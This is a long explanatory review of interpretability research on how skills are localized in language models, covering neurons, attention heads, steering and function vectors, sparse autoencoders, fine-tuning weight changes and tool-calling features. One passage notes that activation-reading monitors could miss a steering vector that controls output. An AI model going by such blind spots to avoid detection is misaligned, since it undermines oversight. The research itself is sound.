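In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that some behaviors localize in small groups of neurons, although the differences above might suggest that skills localize in heads but not in neurons. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, without choosing a skill first, and recorded which neurons most affected each prediction. They then grouped neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and tested these "communities" on new prompts.

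Both tests use the KL divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after an intervention. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. A community counts as necessary if removing it causes a divergence of at least 0.7. It counts as sufficient if the divergence stays at or below 0.2 when the researchers remove the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except for a few that rank among the most important on more than 20 percent of prompts. The sufficiency test leaves all attention heads and all other layers intact, so it measures sufficiency only within the chosen layers.

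Six neurons in one community, spread over six layers, make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the often-important neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, caused a divergence of 0.053.

Testing the neurons one at a time would have missed them. On a sample of 100 prompts, the researchers kept only some of the six:

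| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except the strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| All except those two and a third | 2.20 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

In some communities of neurons, the strongest neuron can perform much of the community's function alone, yet removing it from the full community changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

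Communities of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. They explained the contributions of at least 12 layers on 3.3 percent of prompts. Most of the behaviors are much narrower than a skill. When a language model sorted the communities by function, 42.3 percent completed common phrases such as "each other", and only 3.7 percent retrieved information or computed something. The search covered only the last token of each prompt, so it would have missed mechanisms that span several positions. The remaining 90 percent of prompts may therefore include behaviors that are localized in ways this method can't detect.

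Broader behaviors seem to involve many more neurons than the six used for the "an" rule. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identifies 5,228 neurons in one model, 1.1 percent of its total, that respond to grammatical categories such as nouns and verbs. These neurons are spread over all 32 layers. Disabling them changed the category of the predicted word 41.2 percent of the time on average, so the model's grammar still partly works without them.

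### Skill neurons and their substitutes

Probes can give the impression that skills are in a few neurons and almost everywhere at the same time. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, looked for *skill neurons*, which they defined as neurons from which a classifier can predict the right answer to a task. They used each neuron's gradient, which is how much the probability of an answer changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly:

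gradient ≈ (change in the answer's probability) / (change in activation)

If raising an activation by 2 raises the probability of "yes" by 0.001, the gradient for "yes" is 0.0005. For most neurons in most of the models, the probability changed almost linearly with small changes in activation.

The researchers then looked for neurons whose gradient was reliably highest or lowest for the correct answer, and used their votes to answer new questions. Of the 22 language tasks they tested on Llama2-7B, most needed no more than 256 of the model's 352,256 neurons for the best accuracy. Detecting toxic comments and identifying languages needed eight or fewer. Several tasks that depend on factual knowledge needed more than 256.

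Other neurons also indicate the answer, so this is weaker evidence of localization than it appears. Zhao and colleagues ranked all neurons by how well they indicated the answer and divided them into 5,504 groups of 64. Accuracy declined only gradually from the best groups to the worst, and even the worst did better than guessing. They concluded that skill neurons are widely distributed and can substitute for one another.

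Groups of neurons can substitute for one another as sources of information for a probe, but this doesn't show that they can take over each other's work in the model. A neuron's gradient depends on everything between that neuron and the output, including computations in which the neuron plays no part. The researchers did not remove any groups to see whether the model lost the skill. The six neurons for "an" are better evidence of substitution, because the model's own predictions held up when any one of them was removed.

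On a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, skill neurons still worked when the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the examples in the prompt. But their accuracy fell sharply when the model had to use different answer words. Some skill neurons may therefore indicate a particular answer word more than the ability to compare sentences.

### When removing heads helps

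The studies so far treat a drop in performance as a sign that a part matters, but a part can also make a skill worse. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) removed each head in turn from three models with about 3 billion parameters and measured the effect on one set of questions. They selected the ten heads whose removal helped most, tried removing all 175 combinations of up to three of them, and tested the best combination on new questions.

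Scores rose in all 12 pairs of model and task, without any retraining. The largest gain was in SmolLM3, whose accuracy on arithmetic rose from 70.4 to 83.5 percent. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 68.0 to 74.3 percent on arithmetic and from 47.8 to 53.0 percent on programming problems. Other gains were small enough that chance could explain them. SmolLM3's 1.6 points on programming, for example, amount to 8 problems out of 500. The researchers say they don't know how much the choice of heads would change if the search used different questions.

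To explain how successful training could leave a harmful head in place, they analyzed a small attention model with two tasks. U, V and W are random signals, each either +1 or −1:

task A: the input contains U and V, and the answer is bV

task B: the input contains U and W, and the answer is aU + cW

Task A requires the model to ignore U, and task B requires it to multiply U by a. But the model must use the same multiplier for U in both tasks, so the best compromise is a/2. With a = 2, the multiplier is 1 and the average squared error is 1 on each task. If one head carries only U, removing that head cuts the error on task A to 0 and raises the error on task B to 4.

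Training from small random weights provably concentrates each signal in one of the model's three heads, chosen at random. The probability that the head with U carries neither V nor W is (2/3)², or 4/9. Signals in this model therefore localize without any penalty that encourages it, and they can localize in a place that is bad for one of the tasks.

The proof depends on a very simple architecture that receives the three signals already separated, so it doesn't show why the real models improved. It suggests, however, that raising the score on one task may lower the score on another, and the language models' gains are reported only for the tasks used to choose the heads.

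The result also makes skills harder to locate. If a head both helps and harms performance on the same task, removing it may barely change the score. A change near zero can therefore mean that a part does nothing for the skill or that its effects cancel out.

### Can separate skills be combined?

A useful map of skills should also let researchers predict what happens when a task needs two of them. Li and Li tested this in vision-language models with four skills: counting objects, judging their positions, comparing their sizes and comparing their distances. Counting the apples to the left of a box, for example, requires both counting and judging position.

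For each question, they edited the image so that the correct answer changed, for example from four people to three. Activation patching between the two images then gave each head a score R for each skill. They assigned a head to a skill only if

R for that skill ≥ λ × (its highest R for any other skill)

and chose λ separately for each skill. With λ = 2, a head that scores 3 for counting and 1 for position would count as a counting head, but one that scores 3 and 2 would not.

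To test whether two sets of heads complement each other, the researchers disrupted both and compared the result with disrupting one set plus an equal number of random heads in place of the other:

composability = drop(A and B) − max[drop(A and random), drop(B and random)]

If disrupting the counting and position heads makes the model fail on 40 percent of the questions it had answered correctly, and the two comparisons give 30 and 25 percent, composability is 40 minus 30, or 10 points. A second measure, separability, compares the damage from disrupting the heads for the two skills a task needs with the damage from disrupting the heads for the other two, after subtracting the effect of disrupting random heads.

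| Model | Task | Separability | Composability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Position and size | 29.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Counting and position | 29.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Distance and size | −7.6 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | Position and size | 32.7 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | Counting and position | 35.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | Distance and size | −2.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 | Position and size | 14.8 | 2.4 |
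| Gemma 4 | Counting and position | 5.4 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 4 | Distance and size | −0.3 | 8.9 |

The heads for position and size behaved as separate, complementary skills in all three models, but the heads for distance and size did not. On questions that required both distance and size, disrupting the heads for counting and position did at least as much damage as disrupting the heads for distance and size. One possible reason is that a model has to find the objects before it can compare them, and the heads for counting and position may help it find them.

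A head that seems specific in single-skill tests can still be needed for a combination of skills that its label doesn't suggest. When Li and Li tested distance alone, the two Qwen models had separable distance heads, with scores of 27.6 and 42.6, but those scores did not predict what happened when a question also required comparing sizes.

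## Directions and subspaces in language models

A skill can involve every neuron in a layer and still have an exact location if it occupies a single direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two skills have the directions

u = (0.6, 0.8) for translation,  v = (−0.8, 0.6) for arithmetic

If translation is active with strength 2 and arithmetic with strength 1, the neurons' activations are 2u + v = (0.4, 2.2). Both skills contribute to each number. The dot product with u recovers translation's strength, 0.24 + 1.76 = 2, and the dot product with v recovers arithmetic's, −0.32 + 1.32 = 1. Measuring along u and v instead of along the neurons is called a *change of basis*.

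Zeroing the first neuron leaves (0, 2.2), which lowers translation to 1.76 and raises arithmetic to 1.32. Subtracting 2u instead leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which reduces translation to 0 and keeps arithmetic at 1. The two methods differ more in a large layer. If a direction mixes 4,096 neurons equally, each has a weight of 1/64, and zeroing one of them lowers the skill's strength by only 1/4,096. Removing neurons one at a time would not reveal this skill, although it takes up a single dimension.

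### Task vectors and function vectors

A language model can infer a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot → cold, up → down, big →", it continues with "small". In 2023, Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson found that models condense such examples into a *task vector*. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Researchers record the activations at the last arrow and write them over the activations at the arrow in a new prompt without examples, such as "dark →". The model then gives the opposite of "dark".

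In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, published at about the same time, Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) traced this information to a small number of attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, inserted each average into prompts whose example answers had been scrambled, and kept the heads that did most to restore the right answer. The sum of those heads' average outputs is the *function vector*. Adding it to the residual stream makes the model do the task even in ordinary text.

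The vector seems to start a skill rather than contain it. Its effect is strong in the middle layers and close to zero in the late ones, probably because too few layers remain to carry out the task. Todd and colleagues also found that the vector doesn't work simply by making certain words more likely, and they describe it as a reference to a function.

Function vectors can also be combined, to some extent. Given a list of countries, a model might have to copy the first or last one, or name the capital of the first or last one. Todd and colleagues built a vector for the fourth task from those for the other three:

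last capital ≈ first capital + last copy − first copy

The subtraction removes "first" and "copy" and leaves "last" and "capital". This can only work if vectors for different tasks have parts in common.

### Tasks that resist a single vector

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a simpler recipe:

vector = (mean activation with examples) − (mean activation without examples)

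For each task, the accuracy at the best layer and strength covered a wide range across the six models:

| Task | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plural of a noun | 84.5% | 100% |
| Past tense of a verb | 82.3% | 98.2% |
| First letter of a word | 35.8% | 77.7% |
| Capitalizing a word | 3.0% | 86.5% |
| Spelling a word backward | 2.8% | 39.3% |

Whether a vector works depends on the model as much as on the task. Accuracy at naming the category a word belongs to was 8.5 percent for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 90.2 percent for the base version of Gemma-2-9B. Vectors also worked better on tasks that a model already did fairly well without examples, so they appear to bring out existing skills.

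Some tasks may be impossible with a single task vector. Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like a single example, formed as a weighted mixture of the examples in the original prompt. In a simplified transformer, one example provides only a matrix W of rank one, whose outputs all lie along one line. A two-way task, such as switching the case of any letter, requires W to turn x into y and y into x. Both x and y are outputs of W, so they lie on the same line and y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice must return x, so c² = 1, which leaves only y = x (copying) and y = −x (negation).

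Real models showed the predicted weakness. Dong and colleagues compared ten examples in the prompt with a task vector in Llama-7B:

| Task | Examples, one way | Vector, one way | Examples, both ways | Vector, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| "Go" to "going" | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |

In the two-way letter task, the vector produced the right letter but chose its case almost at random. Translation is weaker evidence, since the model also did poorly when given examples in the prompt. Antonyms, which resemble negation, were an exception, with the vector reaching 73 percent, compared with 83 percent for examples.

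A skill may need several directions. According to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, most interpretability methods could adapt to features with several dimensions, and it matters more that representations are linear, which roughly means that features add up and scale like vectors.

### Controllable but not readable

Probes often find information that a network doesn't use, but Nadaf found vectors that control a model's answer even when a simple readout, the *logit lens*, can't detect that answer. The lens applies the model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer to show which words they would produce. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering passed 10 percent accuracy while the lens did not, even when the right answer only had to be among its top ten words; the reverse happened in three.

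Part of this gap is due to the lens. A small trained network could read the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, so in those cases the information was present in a more complicated form. Nadaf also applied the lens to models without the added vector, and these may not yet have computed the answer. When Nadaf repeated the test during steering, the answer's readability rose sharply in Mistral's intermediate layers but hardly changed in Llama's and Gemma's. A monitor that translates activations into words, for example to detect a direction for misaligned behavior, could therefore miss a vector that is controlling the output.

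### Principal components as skills

Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, derived skills from models' activations, whereas function vectors start from tasks that people have named. They ran models on 50,000 solved math problems, averaged the activations over each solution, and applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at a right angle to the first, and so on. GPT-5 then read the solutions at the two ends of each direction and gave the direction a name.

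In Llama3-8B, the first direction ran from symbolic calculus to conceptual reasoning about discrete objects such as graphs. In Qwen2.5-3B, it contrasted calculus with proofs about strategies in games. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that each model organizes skills differently.

They used the directions mainly to choose training data. Short pilot runs identified a promising direction, and the model then trained on the solutions furthest along it:

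| Model and training data | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, 1,000 random solutions | 30.6% | 76.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama3-8B, 1,000 chosen by direction | 34.5% | 77.5% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 10,000 random solutions | 50.0% | 86.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, best set based on human-defined skills | 59.0% | 85.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 10,000 chosen by direction | 60.8% | 84.5% | 28.0% |

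MATH-500 and AMC contain harder problems than GSM8K. The gains over random data are large for Qwen, but the advantage over human-defined skills averages only 1.4 points. The method also used pilot runs to try many directions and keep the best, which random selection didn't do.

Steering gave a less convincing result. Without it, Llama3-8B solved 71.0 percent of the MATH-500 problems in at least one of eight attempts. Adding the first direction raised this to as much as 75.8 percent, but subtracting it also raised the score, to as much as 74.2 percent. Kang and colleagues tried four strengths of adding and four of subtracting, and all eight improved the score. If the direction controlled one useful skill, subtracting it should have lowered the score. A baseline that was low by chance could explain part of the improvement in both cases.

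The same approach helped with safety training. Attack prompts that looked different often had similar activations, so Kang and colleagues chose prompts whose activations were far apart. After training on 100 of these, a Mistral model refused 498 of about 2,000 new attacks, compared with 461 after training on 100 randomly chosen prompts.

### Do skills lie at right angles?

Kang and colleagues wanted perpendicular directions so that no skill would repeat another, but the names of Llama's directions still overlap. For example, one direction has "elementary numeric computation" at one end, and the next has "short arithmetic answers". Three of the first ten directions have an end that involves calculus, and several have an end that involves proofs.

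PCA always returns orthogonal directions, even when the skills' own directions are not orthogonal. Suppose algebra and calculus have directions a and b, each of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6 between them because they share some computation. If the two skills vary independently and by the same amount, PCA returns the directions a + b and a − b. The first measures how much a solution uses both skills, and the second measures which of the two it uses more. Neither direction represents a single skill, although the second would look much like the contrasts that GPT-5 named.

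Arithmetic with function vectors is another reason to expect overlap. If the vectors for "first capital" and "first copy" are each the sum of two parts and share the part for "first", and the three distinct parts are equally long and perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.5. Forcing the vectors to be perpendicular would hide the part they share.

Right angles don't prove that two skills are separate, either. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Nadaf cites an earlier experiment that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors with the same effect on behavior. A simple calculation shows how this is possible. Let r be the direction that later layers respond to, and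 let each vector be

vᵢ = 0.1r + 0.995sᵢ

where the sᵢ are perpendicular to r and to one another, and later layers ignore them. Any two of these vectors have a cosine of only 0.01, but adding either with a strength of 10 contributes exactly one r. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,095 such vectors.

The angle between two vectors is a poor guide to whether they control the same skill. Nadaf extracted vectors from one wording of a task and used them on another. They usually still worked, and the cosine between the vectors for the two wordings explained at most 1.1 percent of the variation in success beyond what the task itself explained.

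### What sparse autoencoders split and absorb

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require directions to be at right angles to each other, and they can find more directions than a layer has dimensions. They provided much of the evidence that individual neurons are the wrong units to study. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) trained SAEs on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and found thousands of features, many of which were easier to interpret than the neurons. One feature responded to Arabic script, while the most closely related neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

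But the number of features depends partly on the size of the dictionary. When the Anthropic researchers enlarged theirs, a feature for base64, a way of writing files as letters and digits, became three features for different kinds of base64 text, an effect called *feature splitting*. Similarly, a small dictionary might have one feature for writing code, while a larger one might have separate features for Python, SQL and web pages. The claim that code occupies one direction would then be true of the smaller SAE and false of the larger one, even though both describe the same model.

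*Feature absorption* is a more serious problem, because a feature can fail to activate on something it appears to represent. Let c be the direction for code in general and q the direction for what is special about SQL, both of length 1 and at right angles. For SQL, the model's activation is c + q. An SAE with one feature for each direction reconstructs this with two strengths of 1, so the sparsity penalty applies to a sum of 2. If the SQL feature instead points along (c + q)/√2, it reconstructs the activation equally well on its own with a strength of √2, about 1.41. Training therefore favors an SQL feature that has absorbed the general code direction, and the "code" feature does not activate on SQL.

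If a feature appears to represent code but doesn't activate on SQL, someone using it to monitor code would miss SQL, and deleting it would leave the model's handling of SQL unchanged. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on networks with random weights can also score well on common overall measures, so finding interpretable features doesn't prove that the model learned them as units.

### The dispute over neurons

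These problems help explain the renewed interest in neurons. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, the Anthropic researchers scored the median neuron in their small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

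Cammarata also tested superposition's prediction that a network with too few neurons should combine unrelated things in the same neuron. He compared versions of an image model that differed 300-fold in size and found that the smaller ones had coarser neurons instead. For example, one neuron would respond to cars in general, while a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car.

For the neurons that still look mixed, Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization*, in which the set of things a neuron detects grows step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains why one neuron detects all three, but deleting it would still affect the detection of all of them.

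The companion study by Tigges and colleagues is more systematic. It used short written descriptions of neurons to predict, with 95 percent accuracy, whether a neuron would respond to a given passage rather than to random text. Most neurons had a single function or one that clearly dominated, but some were polysemantic.

Critics question how far these results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) points out that the choice of test text matters because interpretability is supposed to reveal unexpected behavior in new situations. In a reply, inneratom-ai raises a problem with mixture-of-experts models, the kind Tigges and colleagues studied. In two such models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, and grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons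 look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used.

Both sides may be right about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because compression is more necessary in the stream and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The argument rests on toy models and related evidence rather than a direct test.

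Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that switches on only in certain contexts, because it always adds the same vector to the stream. In their tests, these vectors steered models about as well as vectors trained for steering. A skill's direction in the stream can thus be the sum of contributions from many neurons, each with one clear function.

Facts seem to be distributed across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represented related concepts, so the fact was "still readable". For Gemma 3, inneratom-ai counted about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model and 286,000 in the largest. These counts overstate how many neurons a single skill needs, because predicting a token also involves grammar, topic and much else.

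Giving each neuron one clear function can increase the number of neurons involved in a skill. In Cammarata's small image models, a single neuron responded to all kinds of cars, so deleting it might have removed much of the network's ability to recognize them. In the larger models, each neuron had a narrower and clearer function, so deleting the same skill would have required finding a neuron for every kind of car.

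## What training changes when a language model learns a new skill

The part of a model that performs a skill can be different from the part that changed when the model learned it. Suppose 10,000 weights compute the answer s to an arithmetic problem, and one more weight, g, controls how much of that answer reaches the output:

output = g × s

Suppose a language model has 10,000 weights that do arithmetic, but it never gives the answer while another weight, g, is 0. Training that raises g to 1 makes the model good at arithmetic by changing only that weight, and copying it into the old model would transfer the skill. But comparing the two models would miss the 10,000 weights that do the arithmetic, because training didn't change them.

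### Grafting a skill onto the old model

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, found early evidence that very few changed weights can be enough. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Then they copied some of the changed weights into the original model, which they called grafting:

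grafted weight = old weight + γ × (new weight − old weight)

The mask γ is 1 for each weight the researchers copied and 0 for the rest. To find it, they started with the weights that fine-tuning had changed most, then adjusted γ for 100 steps to improve the grafted model's performance, allowing it to take values between 0 and 1. The copied weights kept their fine-tuned values.

With the larger training sets, copying 0.01 percent of the weights (fewer than 8,500) recovered at least 95 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. On one set of reviews, the model with the copied weights scored 92.4 percent and the fine-tuned model scored 92.3. Copying the same number of weights, but choosing only those that had changed most, worked far worse, so the size of a weight's change is a poor guide to its importance.

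The result depended on the training algorithm. Panigrahi and colleagues first used plain gradient descent. When they switched to AdamW, which is more common, they found no small graft that worked well until they added a penalty on the total change in the weights.

The grafts also depended on the rest of the model. When the researchers set the other weights to zero instead of their old values, the model failed even when it kept 90 percent of its weights. A graft therefore shows which changes are enough to produce the skill in a model that already has most of what the skill requires.

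### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seemed to change relatively few weights, without any search for a mask. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5 to 96.0 percent of the weights had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, only 6 to 15 percent were unchanged.

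The changed weights were spread across the network, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix. Although the updates changed few weights, they were not limited to a small subspace, since they had 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the highest possible rank. A change to a matrix has full rank if it affects inputs in every direction, and changing a few weights can be enough for that. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix alters 0.1 percent of its weights but can affect every direction.

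Different training runs tended to change the same weights. Two runs with different random seeds each changed 36.7 percent of the weights. If the runs had changed weights at random, 36.7 percent of the weights changed in one would also have changed in the other. The actual overlap was about 60.5 percent.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on answers the model was already likely to give, which requires little change. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left 91.2 percent of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar answers left only 6.8 percent unchanged. Two common methods of keeping a model close to its starting point had little effect on sparsity.

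The researchers also retrained the starting model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. This second model matched or beat the fully trained model on every test, and more than 90 percent of its weights were identical to that model's.

### Small changes that rounding hides

Later researchers showed that much of this sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. Training usually keeps a precise 32-bit copy of each weight, but the model runs on a 16-bit copy in a format called bf16. This format can't represent changes to a weight w that are smaller than roughly |w|/256. For a weight of 0.0156, the limit is about 0.00006. If each training step changes the 32-bit copy by 0.000003, the 16-bit copy stays the same until about 20 steps in the same direction have added up.

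*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99 percent of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99 percent had the same 16-bit value afterward. The paper also cites a finding that weight updates are no longer sparse when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. These results contradict the idea that most weights have no part in learning.

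Weight changes hidden by rounding can have large effects. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, tested a model on 64 logic puzzles after a single training step. Its accuracy rose from 17 to 84 percent with 32-bit weights, but with rounded weights it reached only 19 percent and stayed there for the next two steps. A map of the visible changes can therefore omit changes that together produce most of an improvement.

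Rounding doesn't explain everything, though. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pointed out that Mukherjee and colleagues had counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which can be a large change for a very small weight. Using a test suited to the 16-bit format, they found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

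Zhu and colleagues also compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data, including math and code. In one layer, 55 to 60 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. This overlap disappeared when the researchers rotated the model's weights in a way that preserved its outputs. Which weights change seems to depend mostly on how the pretrained model stores its computations. If training on math and training on code visibly change many of the same weights, those weights are a poor guide to where either skill is.

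### New skills or better use of old ones

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that updates of less than a kilobyte often brought models close to the performance of full fine-tuning, though only with reinforcement learning on large models. A kilobyte can hardly store a method for solving math problems, so the models must already have had most of the method before training.

Steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning also suggest that training can draw on abilities a model already has. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that these vectors matched full training for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) found that the vector in the last layer mostly changed the first word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. An answer that begins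 with "Step" will probably continue with step-by-step reasoning, which the model could already do.

Other researchers think training changes more than this. *Select and Improve* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning both selects reasoning patterns from pretraining and improves them. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes a global reorganization of how activations develop during reasoning. These findings are compatible with small updates, because changing which pattern a model uses first can alter everything it computes afterward.

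Training can also hide a skill without removing it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a study in which preference training changed a model's behavior by bypassing a pretrained ability, which remained in the network.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Comparing activations instead of weights avoids the rounding problem. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It takes both models' activations on the same text, a and b, and describes them with one list of feature strengths z:

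â = D_A z,  b̂ = D_B z

A crosscoder gives each feature one direction in D_A and another in D_B. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder with *dedicated features*, which reserves some features for each model by fixing their directions in the other model at zero. With 8,192 features, for example, it might reserve 819 for each model and share the other 6,554. If training added something to model A that model B lacks, it should appear among A's reserved features.

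Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, used this method to study tool calling in Qwen2.5-3B. Model A had learned to call tools through reinforcement learning, and model B was the original base model. The researchers trained 48 crosscoders with different settings, 36 of them with dedicated features, and replaced each model's activations with the reconstructions. They then counted how often the output named one of the tools listed in the prompt:

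| Activations | Model trained to call tools | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 0% |
| Reconstructed, average of 48 crosscoders | 50.1% | 6.8% |
| Best crosscoder for the trained model | 83% | 0% |
| Worst crosscoder for the trained model | 26% | 2% |
| Best crosscoder for the base model | 57% | 20% |

The reconstruction improved the trained model by an average of 31.1 points, on top of what reinforcement learning had already achieved. The base model gained 6.8 points without any fine-tuning, an effect Shportko and colleagues call *capability spillover*. But across all 48 cases, the base model only named tools in ordinary prose and never produced a tool call in the required format.

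An accurate copy of the activations should have left the score near 19 percent, so the reconstruction must have changed something. The researchers suggest that keeping only the strongest features removes noise. Suppose one strong feature adds 3 to the score for starting a tool call, while 50 weak ones each subtract 0.08. The total is −1, so the model answers in prose. If the crosscoder keeps only the strong feature, the total is 3 and the model calls a tool.

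The training data could also have contributed. Half of it was tool-use examples, so the crosscoders may have pushed activations toward those typical of tool calls. Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the base model alone, with the same data, would help test this. The large differences between settings make the average hard to interpret, and reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with the gain (0.08).

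### One feature for tool calls

Shportko and colleagues also amplified individual features reserved for the trained model. With a crosscoder at layer 13, amplifying one feature raised the tool score by 65 points on 40 prompts. With a crosscoder that had no reserved features, the best result was a gain of 70 points and required 33 features, though two features were enough for a gain of 57.5 points.

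The number of features that carry a skill therefore depends partly on the crosscoder. When the researchers penalized the reserved features, the trained model usually gained less from reconstruction. They infer that information about tools had moved into the shared features, so the reserved ones had not contained all of it. The 65-point gain came from the best of many combinations of features and strengths, and the researchers did not repeat the test on new prompts.

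The feature responds to the markers and standard phrases around tool calls. In one example, the prompt listed seven tools but contained no user request. Without steering, the model asked what the user wanted. With steering, it invented a user who wanted to split a list of numbers, then called the tool for splitting lists. The scoring counted this as correct because the tool was one of the seven. The feature evidently controls the tendency to produce a tool call, which is much narrower than skill at using tools. Shportko and colleagues also describe their results as measuring a propensity.

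### Whether to call a tool, and which one

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied Qwen3-8B's tendency to call tools. They wrote pairs of coding prompts that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. They averaged the difference in layer 24 activations between the paired prompts to get a *tool-call vector*. In new pairs, adding this vector always produced a tool call and subtracting it always prevented one.

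The vector was less reliable in longer interactions. At decision points in recorded customer-service conversations, adding it produced a call in 70.0 percent of cases where the model would otherwise have replied in text, and subtracting it prevented 36.7 percent of calls. Vectors made the same way also worked in six other models, to varying degrees.

The decision passes through one direction, but many parts of the network help set it. Patching a core of 18 components restored the full preference for a tool call, but patching a random set of the same size restored 98 percent of it. When Gong and colleagues instead kept only the most important connections between components, they needed 100,000 to recover 81 percent of the effect.

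Changing a model's activations can partly control which tool it chooses. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations from two or three requests for each tool. Adding the difference between two tools' averages to the activations switched the model to the intended tool in 56 to 78 percent of pairs, depending on the model. With 150 tools instead of 15, the success rate in three models fell to 20–25 percent.

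The correct tool could be read from the activations of even some base models that were bad at calling tools. A separate text encoder, given only the request, could identify the tool about as well. The activations may therefore reflect what the request is about rather than a choice of tool, so this result does not establish that training only connects existing knowledge to the output.

### Planning and long tasks

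There is less evidence about how agents plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes on the activations of an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to predict its moves. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5 percent of the time and a sequence of five moves 7.3 percent of the time. Guessing among four moves would get five in a row right about 0.1 percent of the time, so the activations contain some information about later moves.

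*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds that activations during written reasoning mostly support the next step. An agent that writes down its plan can reread it later, so it may not need to hold the whole plan in its activations. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) reports that agents rely more on deep layers as an interaction gets longer, but this finding is about processing in general and doesn't show where any particular skill is located.

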